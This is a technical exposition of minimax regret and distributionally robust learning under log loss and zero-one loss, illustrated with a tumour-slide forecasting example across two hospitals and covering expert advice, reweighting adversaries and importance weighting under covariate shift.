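Under log loss, the regret of a forecast q when the true distribution is p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)).

Under zero-one loss, if a lottery names label y with probability q(y), its regret is

(largest p(y)) − Σ p(y) q(y),

which is its excess error rate. With two labels this equals the chance of naming the less likely label times |2p − 1|, the gap between the two labels' probabilities. If p is 0.9 and the lottery names "tumour" 80% of the time, the regret is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

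Small departures from the best forecast add less regret under log loss than under zero-one loss. Halving a small error in a reported probability divides the log-loss regret by about four, while halving the chance of naming the wrong label only halves the zero-one regret.

### The hospital range again

For a fixed forecast, regret is a convex function of p under both losses, so it is largest at one end of the range. Moving the forecast towards one end lowers the regret there and raises it at the other, so the maximum regret is smallest when the two are equal. *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025) uses similar reasoning for a learner that predicts one item of a sequence from the others, where any rule with unequal regret across sequences can be improved.

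For log loss and the range 0.4 to 0.95, setting the two regrets equal gives

ln(q/(1 − q)) = (H(0.4) − H(0.95))/0.55 = 0.863,

so q is about 0.70, with a largest regret of 0.197 nats. A forecast of 0.5 has a regret of 0.495 nats if p is 0.95, and a forecast of 0.9 has a regret of 0.751 nats if p is 0.4.

For zero-one loss, a lottery that names "tumour" with probability q has regret 0.2q at p = 0.4 and 0.9(1 − q) at p = 0.95. The two regrets are equal at q = 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, where each is about 0.164. The largest regret is 0.2 for always naming "tumour" and 0.45 for the fair coin.

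The same calculations for the other ranges give the following.

| Range for p | Forecast with least worst-case log loss | Forecast with least worst log-loss regret | Chance of naming "tumour", least worst-case error | Chance of naming "tumour", least worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 to 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
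| 0.1 to 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.53 |

Minimising regret makes the forecaster much less cautious when the range of possible p is modest, but only slightly less cautious when it is wide. Under zero-one loss, it also removes the sudden switch to guessing by a fair coin. If the lowest possible p is 0.49, the forecaster still names "tumour" 98% of the time.

The trade-off from the remaining caution depends on the loss function. Under log loss, a forecast of 0.70 has an expected loss 0.113 nats higher than a forecast of 0.9 if p stays at 0.9, and 0.554 nats lower if p falls to 0.4. It achieves three quarters of the reduction that a forecast of 0.5 would, with less than a third of the increase. Under zero-one loss, the error is linear in q, so partial caution doesn't improve the ratio of increase to reduction. The lottery raises the error by 0.145 if p stays at 0.9 and lowers it by 0.036 if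 p falls to 0.4, the same four-to-one ratio as the fair coin.

*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) calls regret inherently optimistic because it gives missed opportunities in easy cases the same weight as losses in hard ones. A decision that minimises regret can therefore protect less against the worst case than one that ignores the shift.

This can happen with the slides if the training probability is 0.6 and p could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.99. The forecast with the smallest worst-case regret is then 0.74, which is bolder than the training data suggest because the forecaster has so much to gain if p is 0.99. If p is 0.4, that forecast has an expected loss of 0.929 nats, compared with 0.754 for reporting 0.6. Someone who must keep the loss below a fixed limit should therefore look at worst-case loss. However, the same paper gives an example about where to place a hub for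 customers, in which the worst-case cost is unlimited for every location and so can't guide the decision, but the worst-case regret is finite.

### The derived game and the redundancy-capacity theorem

Grünwald and Dawid treat regret with the same tools as loss. In what they call the derived game, Nature picks a distribution from the set and the forecaster pays the regret. Nature may also pick at random, giving distribution P_θ a weight π(θ). A forecaster who knows these weights should respond to the mixture of the distributions, because the entropies subtracted to get the regret don't depend on the forecast. The smallest expected regret is then

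H(mixture) − Σ π(θ) H(P_θ),

the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of its parts. This is also the expected value of information, the amount by which learning θ would lower the expected loss. Grünwald and Dawid prove, under regularity conditions, that the smallest worst-case regret equals the largest value that Nature can give this expression by choosing the weights.

For log loss, the expression is the mutual information between θ and the outcome, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and the result is known as the redundancy-capacity theorem. Redundancy is the extra length of a code designed without knowing the source of the data. Capacity is the most information a noisy channel can carry, and here the channel's input is θ and its output is the outcome. Feder and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*,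 credit Kemperman's 1974 theorem with showing that the optimal forecast exists and is unique whenever the capacity is finite.

In the hospital range, Nature's best weights under log loss are about 0.45 on p = 0.4 and 0.55 on p = 0.95. The mixture has p = 0.703 and entropy 0.608. The average entropy of its two parts is 0.411, and the difference is the 0.197 nats found above. The hospital with p = 0.5, which determined the worst-case forecast, gets no weight. Regret is highest when Nature mixes distributions that are easy to tell apart by their outcomes, and a hospital near the middle of the range is hard to tell from the mixture.

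Under zero-one loss, Nature puts a weight of about 0.82 on p = 0.4 and 0.18 on p = 0.95, which makes the mixture 0.5. The expected loss is then 0.5, while the best forecast for each p would give an average loss of 0.336, so the regret is 0.5 − 0.336 = 0.164. Both outcomes are again equally likely under the mixture, so the forecaster needs the equal-regret condition to find the right lottery.

Forecasters usually have some data before they make a forecast. *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction* (2025) extends the theorem to log-loss forecasts made after seeing a training sample. The smallest worst-case regret then equals the maximum mutual information conditional on the sample, and the optimal forecast is a Bayesian mixture whose weights are Nature's best weights updated on the sample. Nature's best weights can be hard to find, but *Batch Universal Prediction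 via Conditional Additive Smoothing* (2026) points out that any convenient choice of weights gives a lower bound on the smallest worst-case regret.

### An opponent who chooses the sequence

In the most extreme shift, past cases need not resemble future ones. Suppose a new hospital can consult models from ten other hospitals but doesn't know which suits its slides. The slides arrive one at a time, and a pathologist reveals the right label after each forecast. The literature calls these models experts. With N experts and T rounds, regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert. The analysis assumes that an opponent chooses the labels to make the regret large.

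A forecaster who predicts labels by a deterministic rule can be wrong in all T rounds, because the opponent can work out each prediction and choose the other label. If one expert always says "tumour" and another always says "no tumour", one of them is right at least half the time, so the forecaster's regret is at least T/2.

The opponent can do more damage by also choosing the inputs. Vovk's 2006 lecture *Predictions as statements and decisions* places the inputs on a line so that a single threshold separates the two labels. The opponent always picks the label whose sign is opposite to the forecaster's prediction and puts the next input on the matching side of the threshold. The forecaster gets the sign wrong in every round, while the threshold rule makes no errors. Vovk also explains that when the loss is not convex in the prediction, a forecaster may need to randomise its predictions to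 compete with the available rules.

Randomising works for labels as long as the opponent can't see the current draw. Give each expert the weight exp(−η × its errors so far), where η is a positive constant, and name each label with a probability equal to the share of weight on the experts who recommend it. If m is the share on experts who are wrong this round, then m is also the forecaster's chance of error. The round multiplies the total weight by 1 − m + m·exp(−η), and the logarithm of this factor is at most −ηm + η²/8. (At η = 0 the logarithm is 0 with slope −m, and its second derivative is the variance of a zero-or-one variable, which never exceeds 1/4.)

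Let M be the forecaster's expected number of errors and L the best expert's number. The total weight starts at N and ends no lower than exp(−ηL), so

−ηL ≤ ln N − ηM + η²T/8, or M − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right side is smallest at η = √(8 ln N/T), where it equals √((T ln N)/2). For ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 33.9 errors. No method could do much better in general. If the labels are fair coin tosses and the ten experts guess independently, every forecaster makes 500 errors on average, but the luckiest expert makes about 24 fewer.

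Log loss needs no lottery. Start with a weight of 1/N on each expert, multiply each weight by the probability that the expert gave to the actual outcome, and report the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. This is a Bayesian mixture. Let Qᵢ be the product of the probabilities that expert i gave to the T actual outcomes. The probability that the mixture gives to the whole sequence is

(Q₁ + … + Q_N)/N ≥ (largest Qᵢ)/N.

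Taking minus the logarithm of both sides shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds the best expert's by at most ln N. For ten experts that is 2.3 nats, regardless of how long the sequence is or who chooses it. This bound can't be improved, because if each expert is certain of a different sequence, any forecaster must give at least one of those ten sequences a probability of 1/10 or less.

One can't compare 2.3 nats with 33.9 errors directly, because the units differ. A regret of 2.3 nats means the best expert gave the whole sequence ten times the probability that the mixture did. The growth rates are easier to compare. After 100,000 rounds, the bound for labels is 339 errors, while the bound for log loss is still 2.3 nats.

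A forecaster with low log-loss regret can still make many more errors than the best expert when the forecasts are turned into labels. Suppose one expert always gives "tumour" a probability of 0.9 and another always gives it 0.1. The forecaster's mixture of the two starts at 0.5, and the forecaster breaks ties by naming "tumour". The opponent picks "no tumour", which moves the mixture to 0.18, and then picks "tumour", which moves it back to 0.5. After 1,000 rounds of this, the log-loss regret is zero, because both experts and the mixture have given the sequence the same probability. But the forecaster's label has been wrong 1,000 times, while each expert's top label has been wrong only 500 times.

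Hiding forecasts from the opponent helps the forecaster less under log loss. In a setting with two labels and changing inputs, *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy* (2025) finds that the smallest worst-case regret stays the same if the opponent must choose the inputs from the earlier labels alone, without seeing the forecasts. Real shifts are rarely this adversarial, and researchers also study weaker opponents. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (2026) considers log loss against "smoothed" opponents, who can't concentrate their inputs on a few points much more heavily than some base distribution does. The paper drops earlier work's assumption that the forecaster has access to that distribution.

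### When every model in the class is wrong

Most models have continuous parameters, so the finite list of experts becomes a class of distributions, and regret compares the forecaster with the best member of the class. Feder and Polyanskiy ask how much it matters if no distribution in the class is the true one. They compare three versions of the smallest achievable worst-case log-loss regret. The lowest is for data drawn from a member of the class, the middle one is for independent draws from one arbitrary distribution, and the highest is for arbitrary sequences.

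Feder and Polyanskiy's main example is a class of normal distributions in d dimensions with known variance and an unknown mean. Compared with data drawn from a distribution in the class, arbitrary sequences add d/2 nats to the total regret, while independent draws from any distribution add an amount that vanishes as the sample grows. With one dimension, 1,000 observations and a mean known only to lie in an interval of length 10, their asymptotic formula gives a regret of about 4.3 nats for independent draws, whether or not the distribution is in the class, and 4.8 for arbitrary sequences. The usual optimal methods for data from the class and for arbitrary sequences do not achieve the lower regret when independent draws can come from any distribution, so they built a predictor with extra protection against very large values in the data.

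They also prove that for many other classes the regret is close to what it would be if the truth lay in a slightly enlarged version of the class. There are exceptions. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (Vituri and Feder, 2026) describes one of their examples, in which the capacity of the class grows like ln n, but the capacity of any slight enlargement grows like the square of ln n.

Vituri and Feder extend the theory to forecasts made from a batch of training data. Their work shows that low regret does not guarantee low loss. In one of their examples, the true distribution may include outcomes to which every model in the class assigns zero probability. Such a distribution does not raise the worst-case regret, because the best model in the class would also have an infinite loss. The smallest worst-case regret is still about k/(2n), where k is the number of free parameters in the class and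 n the sample size, just as if the class were correct. The regret bound therefore does not protect patients at the second hospital who have a rare tumour type that all the models rule out. Feder and Polyanskiy similarly note that, for the bell curves, the regret can stay bounded even when the forecaster and the best model both have infinite expected loss.

Regret also depends on whether the forecaster may average models. Duchi, Marsden and Valiant (2021), in *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning*, compare *proper* learners, which must choose a forecast from the model class, with *improper* ones, which may average several. (This use of "proper" is unrelated to proper scores.) They assume that the true distribution is within a total variation distance γ of the class, which means that some model in the class gives every event a probability within γ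 of its true one. For a broad range of losses and models, a proper learner's total regret over n cases can grow at least as fast as √(γn). An improper learner that averages models by their past performance has total regret of at most about d ln n, where d is the number of parameters, whatever the true distribution.

In logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, Duchi and colleagues find that proper learners can stay at the slow rate until n is roughly exp(b/2), where b is the largest log-odds the model can produce. If b is 20, that is about 22,000 cases. The loss curve is nearly flat where the model is very confident, so the data give little information about which parameters are best, yet a few confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. A proper learner can't report an average of logistic curves, because that average is usually not a logistic curve. With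 more data the average settles on the best single model, so the freedom to predict outside the model class eventually does no harm.

These results hold even when the model is wrong, but most assume that the data keep coming from the same distribution. The arbitrary-sequence results allow the distribution to change, but they compare the forecaster only with one fixed model.

### Regret when the target distribution moves

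Nietert and Kuhn study linear regression with squared loss when the distribution changes between training and use. The target may be any distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the training distribution. (This distance measures how far the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.) For very small shifts, ordinary least squares, worst-case-loss training and minimax-regret training all have regret of the same order.

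For larger shifts, least squares can have unlimited regret even on well-behaved problems, while minimax-regret training and least squares with a penalty on the size of the coefficient matrix both achieve the best possible rate. Worst-case-loss training also achieves this rate when there is only one quantity to predict, but with m quantities and m inputs, its worst regret can be larger by a factor that grows like √m. These rates are for squared loss and don't transfer directly to log loss or zero-one loss, but they show that the difference between minimising loss and minimising regret can depend on the size of the problem.

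*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a stronger guarantee for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. It proves that a policy is nearly optimal under every possible shift exactly when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In the hospital range, no single forecast can be nearly optimal at both p = 0.4 and p = 0.95, and even the best one has a regret of 0.197 nats at each end.

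More data can lower worst-case regret, but only if Nature must commit to one process for generating the signals. In *Learning Against Nature* (2026), a decision maker chooses a rule for turning n signals into beliefs, and Nature chooses how the signals arise. If the decision maker fixes the rule before seeing the signals, Nature must choose one process for every possible set of signals. If the decision maker instead solves a new worst-case problem after seeing the signals, Nature can choose a different process to fit each set, and the smallest worst-case regret stays the same however large n becomes.

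## Shifts that reweight the training data

In the examples so far, the uncertainty set was a range for a single probability. For a model trained on thousands of slides, it has to be a set of joint distributions over slides and labels. A common way to build this set is to let an adversary, in the role of Nature, reweight the training cases. The adversary puts more weight on the cases where the model does badly.

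The weight r on a case is its probability density in use divided by its density in training, so the weights average 1. A budget δ keeps the adversary from putting all the weight on one bad case. It caps the average of f(r), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. This average is called an f-divergence. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses f(r) = r ln r, and the Pearson divergence uses f(r) = (r − 1)². With n training cases and losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the robust model is the one that minimises

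max over r of (1/n) Σ rᵢ ℓᵢ.

The adversary can make cases seen in training more or less common, and can change how often a given kind of slide has a tumour. However large its budget, it can't add cases that had probability zero in training, such as slides with a stain that the first hospital never used.

### Why the ranking of classifiers does not change

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) showed in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this adversary is of little use for choosing a classifier. Their Theorem 1 concerns classifiers that give each input a fixed label. If a classifier's worst-case error is below 1, it is lower than a second classifier's worst-case error exactly when the first classifier also has the lower ordinary error. If a classifier's worst-case error is 1, every classifier with the same or a higher ordinary error also has a worst-case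 error of 1.

The zero-one loss of a fixed label is either 0 or 1, so the adversary gains by putting more weight on mistakes, and gains equally from each one. Because f is convex, spreading the weight evenly over the mistakes never uses more of the budget than spreading it unevenly. The worst-case error therefore depends only on how many mistakes there are.

The worst-case error also rises with the classifier's original error rate. Suppose the KL budget is 0.1 and a classifier is wrong on 10% of cases. The adversary can give each mistake a weight of 2.57 and each correct case a weight of 0.83, which makes the error 0.257. If the classifier were wrong on 12% of cases, reaching 0.257 would require a KL divergence of only 0.07, so the adversary could raise the error further.

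| Ordinary error | Worst-case error with a KL budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.51 |

The right-hand column may be useful as a warning, but it can't change anyone's choice between two classifiers. Hu and colleagues point out that the same is true of settings such as the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple). The setting with the lowest worst-case error is also the one with the lowest ordinary error.

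### Training with a steeper loss

Zero-one loss is hard to minimise directly, so people usually train classifiers with a smoother substitute such as log loss. The substitute takes many values, so the adversary weights mistakes differently depending on their loss. With the KL divergence, the weight on an example with loss ℓ is proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), where a larger budget means a smaller γ.

For log loss, exp(ℓ/γ) equals q to the power −1/γ, where q is the probability given to the true label, so with γ = 1 the weight is proportional to 1/q. Multiplying the slope of log loss, −1/q, by this weight gives −1/q², which is the slope of 1/q − 1. Training the robust model therefore has the same effect as minimising 1/q − 1. This function is called the exponential loss because it equals exp(−m), where m is the log-odds of the true label. It is close to log loss at q = 0.9 (0.111 compared with 0.105)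 but much larger at q = 0.01 (99 compared with 4.6).

Hu and colleagues call one loss steeper than another if its slope equals the other's slope times a factor that never falls as the loss grows. Their Theorem 3 covers a finite training sample and any model that has a single real-valued output and can be trained by gradient descent, such as a neural network for binary classification. Every stationary point of the robust problem, where small changes in the parameters bring no first-order improvement, is also a stationary point of standard training with some steeper loss. If the model is linear in its parameters and the original loss is convex, any such point minimizes both objectives. The steeper loss depends on the adversary's weights at the solution, so one usually can't write it down in advance.

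A steeper loss doesn't necessarily change the predicted labels. Suppose a model gives every slide the same forecast, and 90% of the slides show a tumour. The expected value of 1/q − 1 is lowest when the odds of a tumour are √9 = 3, which is a forecast of 0.75. This is more cautious than 0.9, but "tumour" is still the likelier label. The earlier method for ranges gives the same forecast, because γ = 1 corresponds here to a KL budget of 0.092, which allows the share of slides with tumours to fall to 0.75.

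Theorem 2 extends this to every input at once. Its assumptions are strong: the learner knows the training distribution exactly and can use any measurable function of the input, and f is differentiable. The substitute loss must also treat the labels symmetrically and be classification-calibrated, meaning that minimising it leads to the most probable label. Log loss meets both conditions. The robust model then predicts the label that is most probable in training at almost every input to which the adversary gives nonzero weight. With the KL divergence and a bounded loss, that is almost every input in the training distribution.

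The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robust model predicted the less probable label for some kind of slide. It would do so only if the adversary had put more weight on that label than on the other. But the model's loss is lower on the label it predicts, so the adversary could raise the loss by moving weight to the other label.

A KL budget of 0.51 or more is large enough for the share of tumours to fall from 0.9 to 0.5. The robust forecast is then 0.5, so the label depends on how the software breaks ties.

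Hu and colleagues conclude that a steeper loss does more harm than good in classification, because it makes the model sensitive to outliers. With γ = 1, a slide whose recorded label gets probability 0.01 counts 90 times as much as one whose label gets 0.9. If the first slide was mislabelled, that extra weight pushes the model to fit an error. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) describes the opposite approach, which searches the same kind of set for the weights that make the loss smallest. High-loss cases then count for less, because they are assumed to be more likely to have wrong labels. A learner can't determine from the training loss alone whether a high-loss case is mislabelled or resembles the cases it will see at the next hospital.

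### An adversary with less freedom

The proofs of all three theorems rely on the adversary's freedom to weight every case separately. Hu and colleagues propose sorting the training cases into groups and giving each group one weight. The groups might be labels, subtypes of a disease, or times and places of data collection. The user has to choose them using knowledge of how the world might change. The distribution within each group must stay the same, so only the sizes of the groups can shift.

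The ranking of classifiers can now change. For the Pearson divergence and a budget that is not too large, the worst-case error is

ordinary error + √δ × (standard deviation of the error across groups).

Suppose 80% of slides have a common stain and 20% a rare one. Classifier A misclassifies 5% of the common slides and 35% of the rare ones, while classifier B misclassifies 12% and 16%. A has the lower ordinary error, 0.110 against 0.128. But the standard deviations of the error rate across stains are 0.120 for A and 0.016 for B, so with δ = 0.5 the worst-case errors are 0.195 and 0.139. A hospital that expects more of the rare stain should prefer B.

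The researchers tested the idea on eight standard datasets, using linear models trained with log loss and a KL budget of 0.5. They compared standard training with training against an adversary that weights each case separately and training against one that weights groups. The table gives results for five datasets, averaged over 50 random splits, with the labels as groups.

| Dataset | Ordinary error (%): standard / case weights / group weights | Worst-case error over group sizes (%): standard / case weights / group weights |
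|---|---|---|
| adult | 15.3 / 15.4 / 18.7 | 30.4 / 30.4 / 19.1 |
| blood | 22.4 / 26.7 / 33.4 | 62.3 / 53.5 / 36.7 |
| letter | 14.3 / 15.2 / 19.3 | 36.6 / 34.7 / 22.5 |
| MNIST | 10.0 / 11.5 / 12.7 | 14.4 / 15.9 / 13.8 |
| satimage | 25.2 / 30.8 / 32.2 | 39.5 / 47.9 / 39.6 |

Training against case weights gave a higher average error than standard training on all eight datasets. By Theorem 1, its worst-case error over case weights must also be higher, so the method did worse even on the zero-one version of the worst-case loss it was built to minimize. On satimage, standard training's average error of 25.2% corresponds to a worst case of about 73%, and the method's 30.8% corresponds to about 79%. The researchers suspect that the method's sensitivity to outliers is the cause.

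Group weights lowered the worst-case error over group sizes on seven of the eight datasets, all but satimage, and in all four tests where the groups were subtypes of the labels. They sometimes raised the ordinary error substantially. On the blood data, the worst-case error fell by 26 points, but the ordinary error rose by 11. The test used the same groups and budget as the training, so these results describe the case where the user has guessed the form of the shift correctly.

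### The same experiments under log loss

Hu and colleagues also report these models' log loss in an appendix. For the four datasets with two labels, the log losses look very different from the error rates.

| Dataset | Ordinary log loss: standard / case weights | Worst-case log loss: standard / case weights |
|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.33 / 0.65 | 1.28 / 0.69 |
| blood | 0.52 / 0.69 | 1.04 / 0.69 |
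| fourclass | 0.51 / 0.69 | 0.91 / 0.69 |
| phishing | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.86 / 0.59 |

On the adult data, the two methods have almost the same error rate, 15.3% and 15.4%, but the robust model nearly halves the worst-case log loss. Its predicted labels are almost the same as the other model's, but its probabilities are much closer to one half. Theorem 3's result is desirable here, because someone who uses the probabilities and is scored by log loss wants the protection that the steeper loss provides. The researchers make a similar point about regression, where models are typically trained and used under the same loss.

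Still, a forecast of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69, so the robust model has apparently stopped using its inputs on the blood and fourclass data. A KL budget of 0.5 is very large. Without useful inputs, it justifies a forecast of 0.5 whenever the more common label has a share below about 0.9. The Pearson divergence with the same nominal budget is milder because it penalizes large weights more heavily. It would let a label's share fall from 0.9 only to 0.69. With it, the robust model's ordinary log loss on the adult data was 0.41 instead of 0.33, and its worst case was 0.61 instead of 0.69. Anyone who uses these methods for forecasts should probably work out how far a budget lets label shares shift before training.

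### What randomised predictions add

Theorem 1 assumes fixed labels and fails without them. For example, a single kind of slide might have label 1 in 70% of cases and label 0 in the rest. An adversary whose only limit is a maximum weight of 2 can raise the share of label 0 from 30% to 60%, or the share of label 1 from 70% to 100%.

| Prediction | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always name label 1 (zero-one loss) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
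| Always name label 0 (zero-one loss) | 0.7 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin (zero-one loss) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forecast 0.7 for label 1 (log loss) | 0.611 | 0.865 |
| Forecast 0.5 for label 1 (log loss) | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The two fixed labels rank in the same order in both columns, as the theorem requires. The coin and, under log loss, the forecast of 0.5 don't follow this pattern because reweighting can't change their expected loss. The equivalence with standard training therefore applies to fixed labels and need not hold for randomized predictions or reported probabilities.

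In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) built a training method on this gap. They cap each weight at 1/α, which makes the worst-case loss the average over the worst fraction α of the cases. For a classifier that predicts fixed labels, the worst-case error equals the ordinary error divided by α, up to a maximum of 1, so standard training is again optimal. They prove that a randomised classifier never has a higher worst-case error than a fixed one with the same ordinary error.

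Their example has five classifiers, each wrong on 10% of cases, and no two are wrong on the same case. For any single classifier, the worst tenth of cases are all mistakes, so the worst-case error with α = 0.1 is 1. If the user draws one of the five at random for each case, no case has an error probability above 0.2, and the worst-case error falls to 0.2. Their algorithm searches for such a set of classifiers by repeatedly raising the weight of the cases that the current classifiers get wrong and training another one. On four benchmark datasets, it did better on the worst cases than training a single fixed classifier.

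In this example, however, a majority vote does better than the lottery. At least four of the five classifiers are right on every case, so the vote makes no mistakes. Yudkowsky would look for this kind of improvement. Zhai and colleagues assume that each input has only one true label, so in principle better classifiers could remove every error. But in the example with 70% and 30%, the label itself is uncertain, and no vote can do better than naming label 1.

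### Models that fit every training case

Large neural networks pose a different difficulty. They often have more parameters than training cases, so they can reduce the loss to almost zero on every case. The adversary can then barely raise the average loss by reweighting the cases, because any weighted average of near-zero losses is also near zero.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, studied which model training converges to in this situation. Their results cover both fixed weights and weights that change during training, as long as each weight converges to a positive value. In a linear model trained with squared loss, each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only how much of each input is added. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one total combination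 fits all the labels, so every weighting leads to the same model. The researchers checked this with a 784-parameter model and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Standard training, fixed group weights and adversarial group weights all converged to the same parameters.

Under log loss, the parameters grow without limit because a predicted probability can approach 1 but never reach it. For linear models, their direction still converges to that of the largest-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training case as far as possible from the boundary between the labels. This direction doesn't depend on how the training cases are weighted.

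This affects probabilities as well as labels. A model that fits every training label gives each one a probability near 1, so reweighting can't make its forecasts more cautious. The cautious forecasts in the earlier experiments came from linear models with far more cases than inputs, such as 32,561 cases and 123 inputs in the adult data.

A penalty on large parameters can restore the influence of the weights, but Zhai and colleagues show that for very wide networks it must be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Their theory assumes linear models or extremely wide networks, and very long training. Stopping early has helped robust methods on some easy tasks, but Zhai and colleagues cite tests on real applications where it gave no significant advantage. They suggest more varied data, a better starting point from pretraining, or a loss that falls more slowly than log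 loss as the model becomes confident, so that the weights still affect the final classifier.

### When reweighting has helped

More recent work gives a mixed answer. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, put several robust methods into one training procedure and let an automatic search choose among them. For the reweighting step, they replace the average loss with

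τ ln Σ p_g exp(ℓ_g/τ),

where p_g is the share of group g and ℓ_g its average loss. A large τ gives nearly the ordinary average, and a small one gives nearly the loss of the worst group. If each case is its own group, this is the unrestricted KL adversary. In tests on images and on models of human preferences, the best method varied with the task, the measure of performance and the data used for tuning. Well-chosen combinations often beat the best single method.

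Hanselle and colleagues also found that whether Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of cases, is equivalent to standard training can depend on the loss. It doesn't change the solution of linear regression with squared loss, but it can change the solution for a linear classifier with log loss.

Weights can also come from knowledge of the shift instead of from the losses. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) treats changes over time as random rather than adversarial and analyses the expected excess loss of weighted training. The analysis may explain why exponential weighting, which gives older data progressively less weight, works well in practice.

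Other robust methods let the adversary change the cases themselves, within a given Wasserstein distance of the training data. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives bounds for the target distribution that show a potential advantage over standard training. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Justin and colleagues, 2025) uses log loss and lets the user specify which inputs are likely to shift, and by how much. Its model reduced average calibration error (the mismatch between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies) by up to 36% and worst-case calibration error by up to 42%, compared with an earlier robust model that treated all inputs as equally likely to shift. As with the group weights, the improvement came from using more information about the shift to constrain the adversary.

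## Shifts in the inputs alone

Group weights did better than case weights because they were based on an assumption about what could change. Covariate shift is a stronger assumption of the same kind. The distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y | x), does not. The second hospital may see older patients or use a rare stain more often, but slides that look exactly alike have the same chance of showing a tumour at either hospital.

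Part of the shift is visible in advance, because the second hospital can supply slides before any pathologist has labelled them. Comparing them with the training slides gives an estimate of the density ratio,

ρ(x) = p_train(x) / p_use(x),

the probability density of input x in training divided by its density in use. A ratio of 0.1 means that slides like x are ten times as common at the second hospital as they were in training.

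A model that had learned P(y | x) exactly for every slide would need no correction. Real models have limited data and flexibility, so they tend to be least reliable on slides where ρ(x) is small, and the second hospital sees those slides more often than the first did.

### Importance weighting

The usual remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training case by 1/ρ(x). The training density then cancels:

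Σ p_train(x) × (p_use(x)/p_train(x)) × loss(x) = Σ p_use(x) × loss(x).

With unlimited data, weighted training therefore minimises the expected loss at the second hospital for any loss function, provided only that every input seen there could also have appeared in training.

With limited data the method can be unstable. Suppose a rare stain appears on 5% of training slides but on half the slides at the second hospital. Rare slides have a density ratio of 0.1 and a weight of 10, while common slides have a ratio of 1.9 and a weight of 0.53. In a training set of 100 slides, the five rare ones carry half the total weight. By a standard formula, the weighted average of the losses is only about as precise as an ordinary average over 19 slides. Another sample of 100 could easily contain two or eight rare slides. A wrong label on one rare slide distorts the weighted average as much as wrong labels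 on 19 common ones.

Large weights do more harm under log loss than under zero-one loss. If the model gives a probability of 0.01 to the true label of a rare slide with weight 10, that slide adds 10 × 4.61 ≈ 46 nats to the weighted total, and training will change the model a lot to reduce this. Under zero-one loss, the same slide can add at most 10.

As Liu and Ziebart explain in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014), a few heavily weighted cases often dominate the training loss, and they change from one sample to the next. The model then tends to make overconfident predictions in use. The known guarantees for importance weighting need the average weight over the inputs in use to be finite, and this fails surprisingly early. If a measurement is normally distributed at both hospitals with the same mean, the average is already infinite when the standard deviation at the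 second is 1.5 times that at the first. (The limit is √2, or about 1.41.)

The weights also have to be estimated from data. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) warns that replacing the true ratio with an estimate can make the result highly variable unless the estimate is accurate. Its method adds a preliminary regression model and a correction term, which together cancel the leading error from the estimated ratio. But the method applies to squared error, not to either of the losses compared here.

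A common way to estimate the ratio is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from inputs in use. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a slide a 90% chance of coming from the training set, its estimated ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, prove guarantees for this approach for estimating the average of a bounded function in use. For a broad family of distributions that includes the normal, their bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 256. They also discard cases whose estimated weight exceeds a threshold. Such guarantees can cover an error rate, which is the average of a bounded quantity, but log loss is unbounded and would have to be truncated first.

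The problem is easier if the second hospital can label a few slides of its own. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) studies classifiers trained on labelled samples from both places and judged by their error at the second. It does not assume that P(y | x) stays the same. The user must choose how much weight to give each sample. With 1,000 old slides and 50 new ones, giving the two samples equal total weight makes each new slide count 20 times as much as an old one.

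### An adversary who chooses the labels

Liu and Ziebart proposed a different response in 2014, which they call robust bias-aware prediction. It treats the inputs at the second hospital as known and the label probabilities as uncertain. An adversary picks P(y | x) for every input, subject to a constraint from the training data, rather than reweighting training cases as in the previous section.

The constraint uses features f(x, y), which are numbers computed from an input and a label, such as 1 for a slide that has large nuclei and a tumour and 0 for any other. Let c be the average of f in the training data. The forecaster solves

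min over q of max over P of E_use[−Σ P(y | x) ln q(y | x)],

where P must satisfy E_train[Σ P(y | x) f(x, y)] = c.

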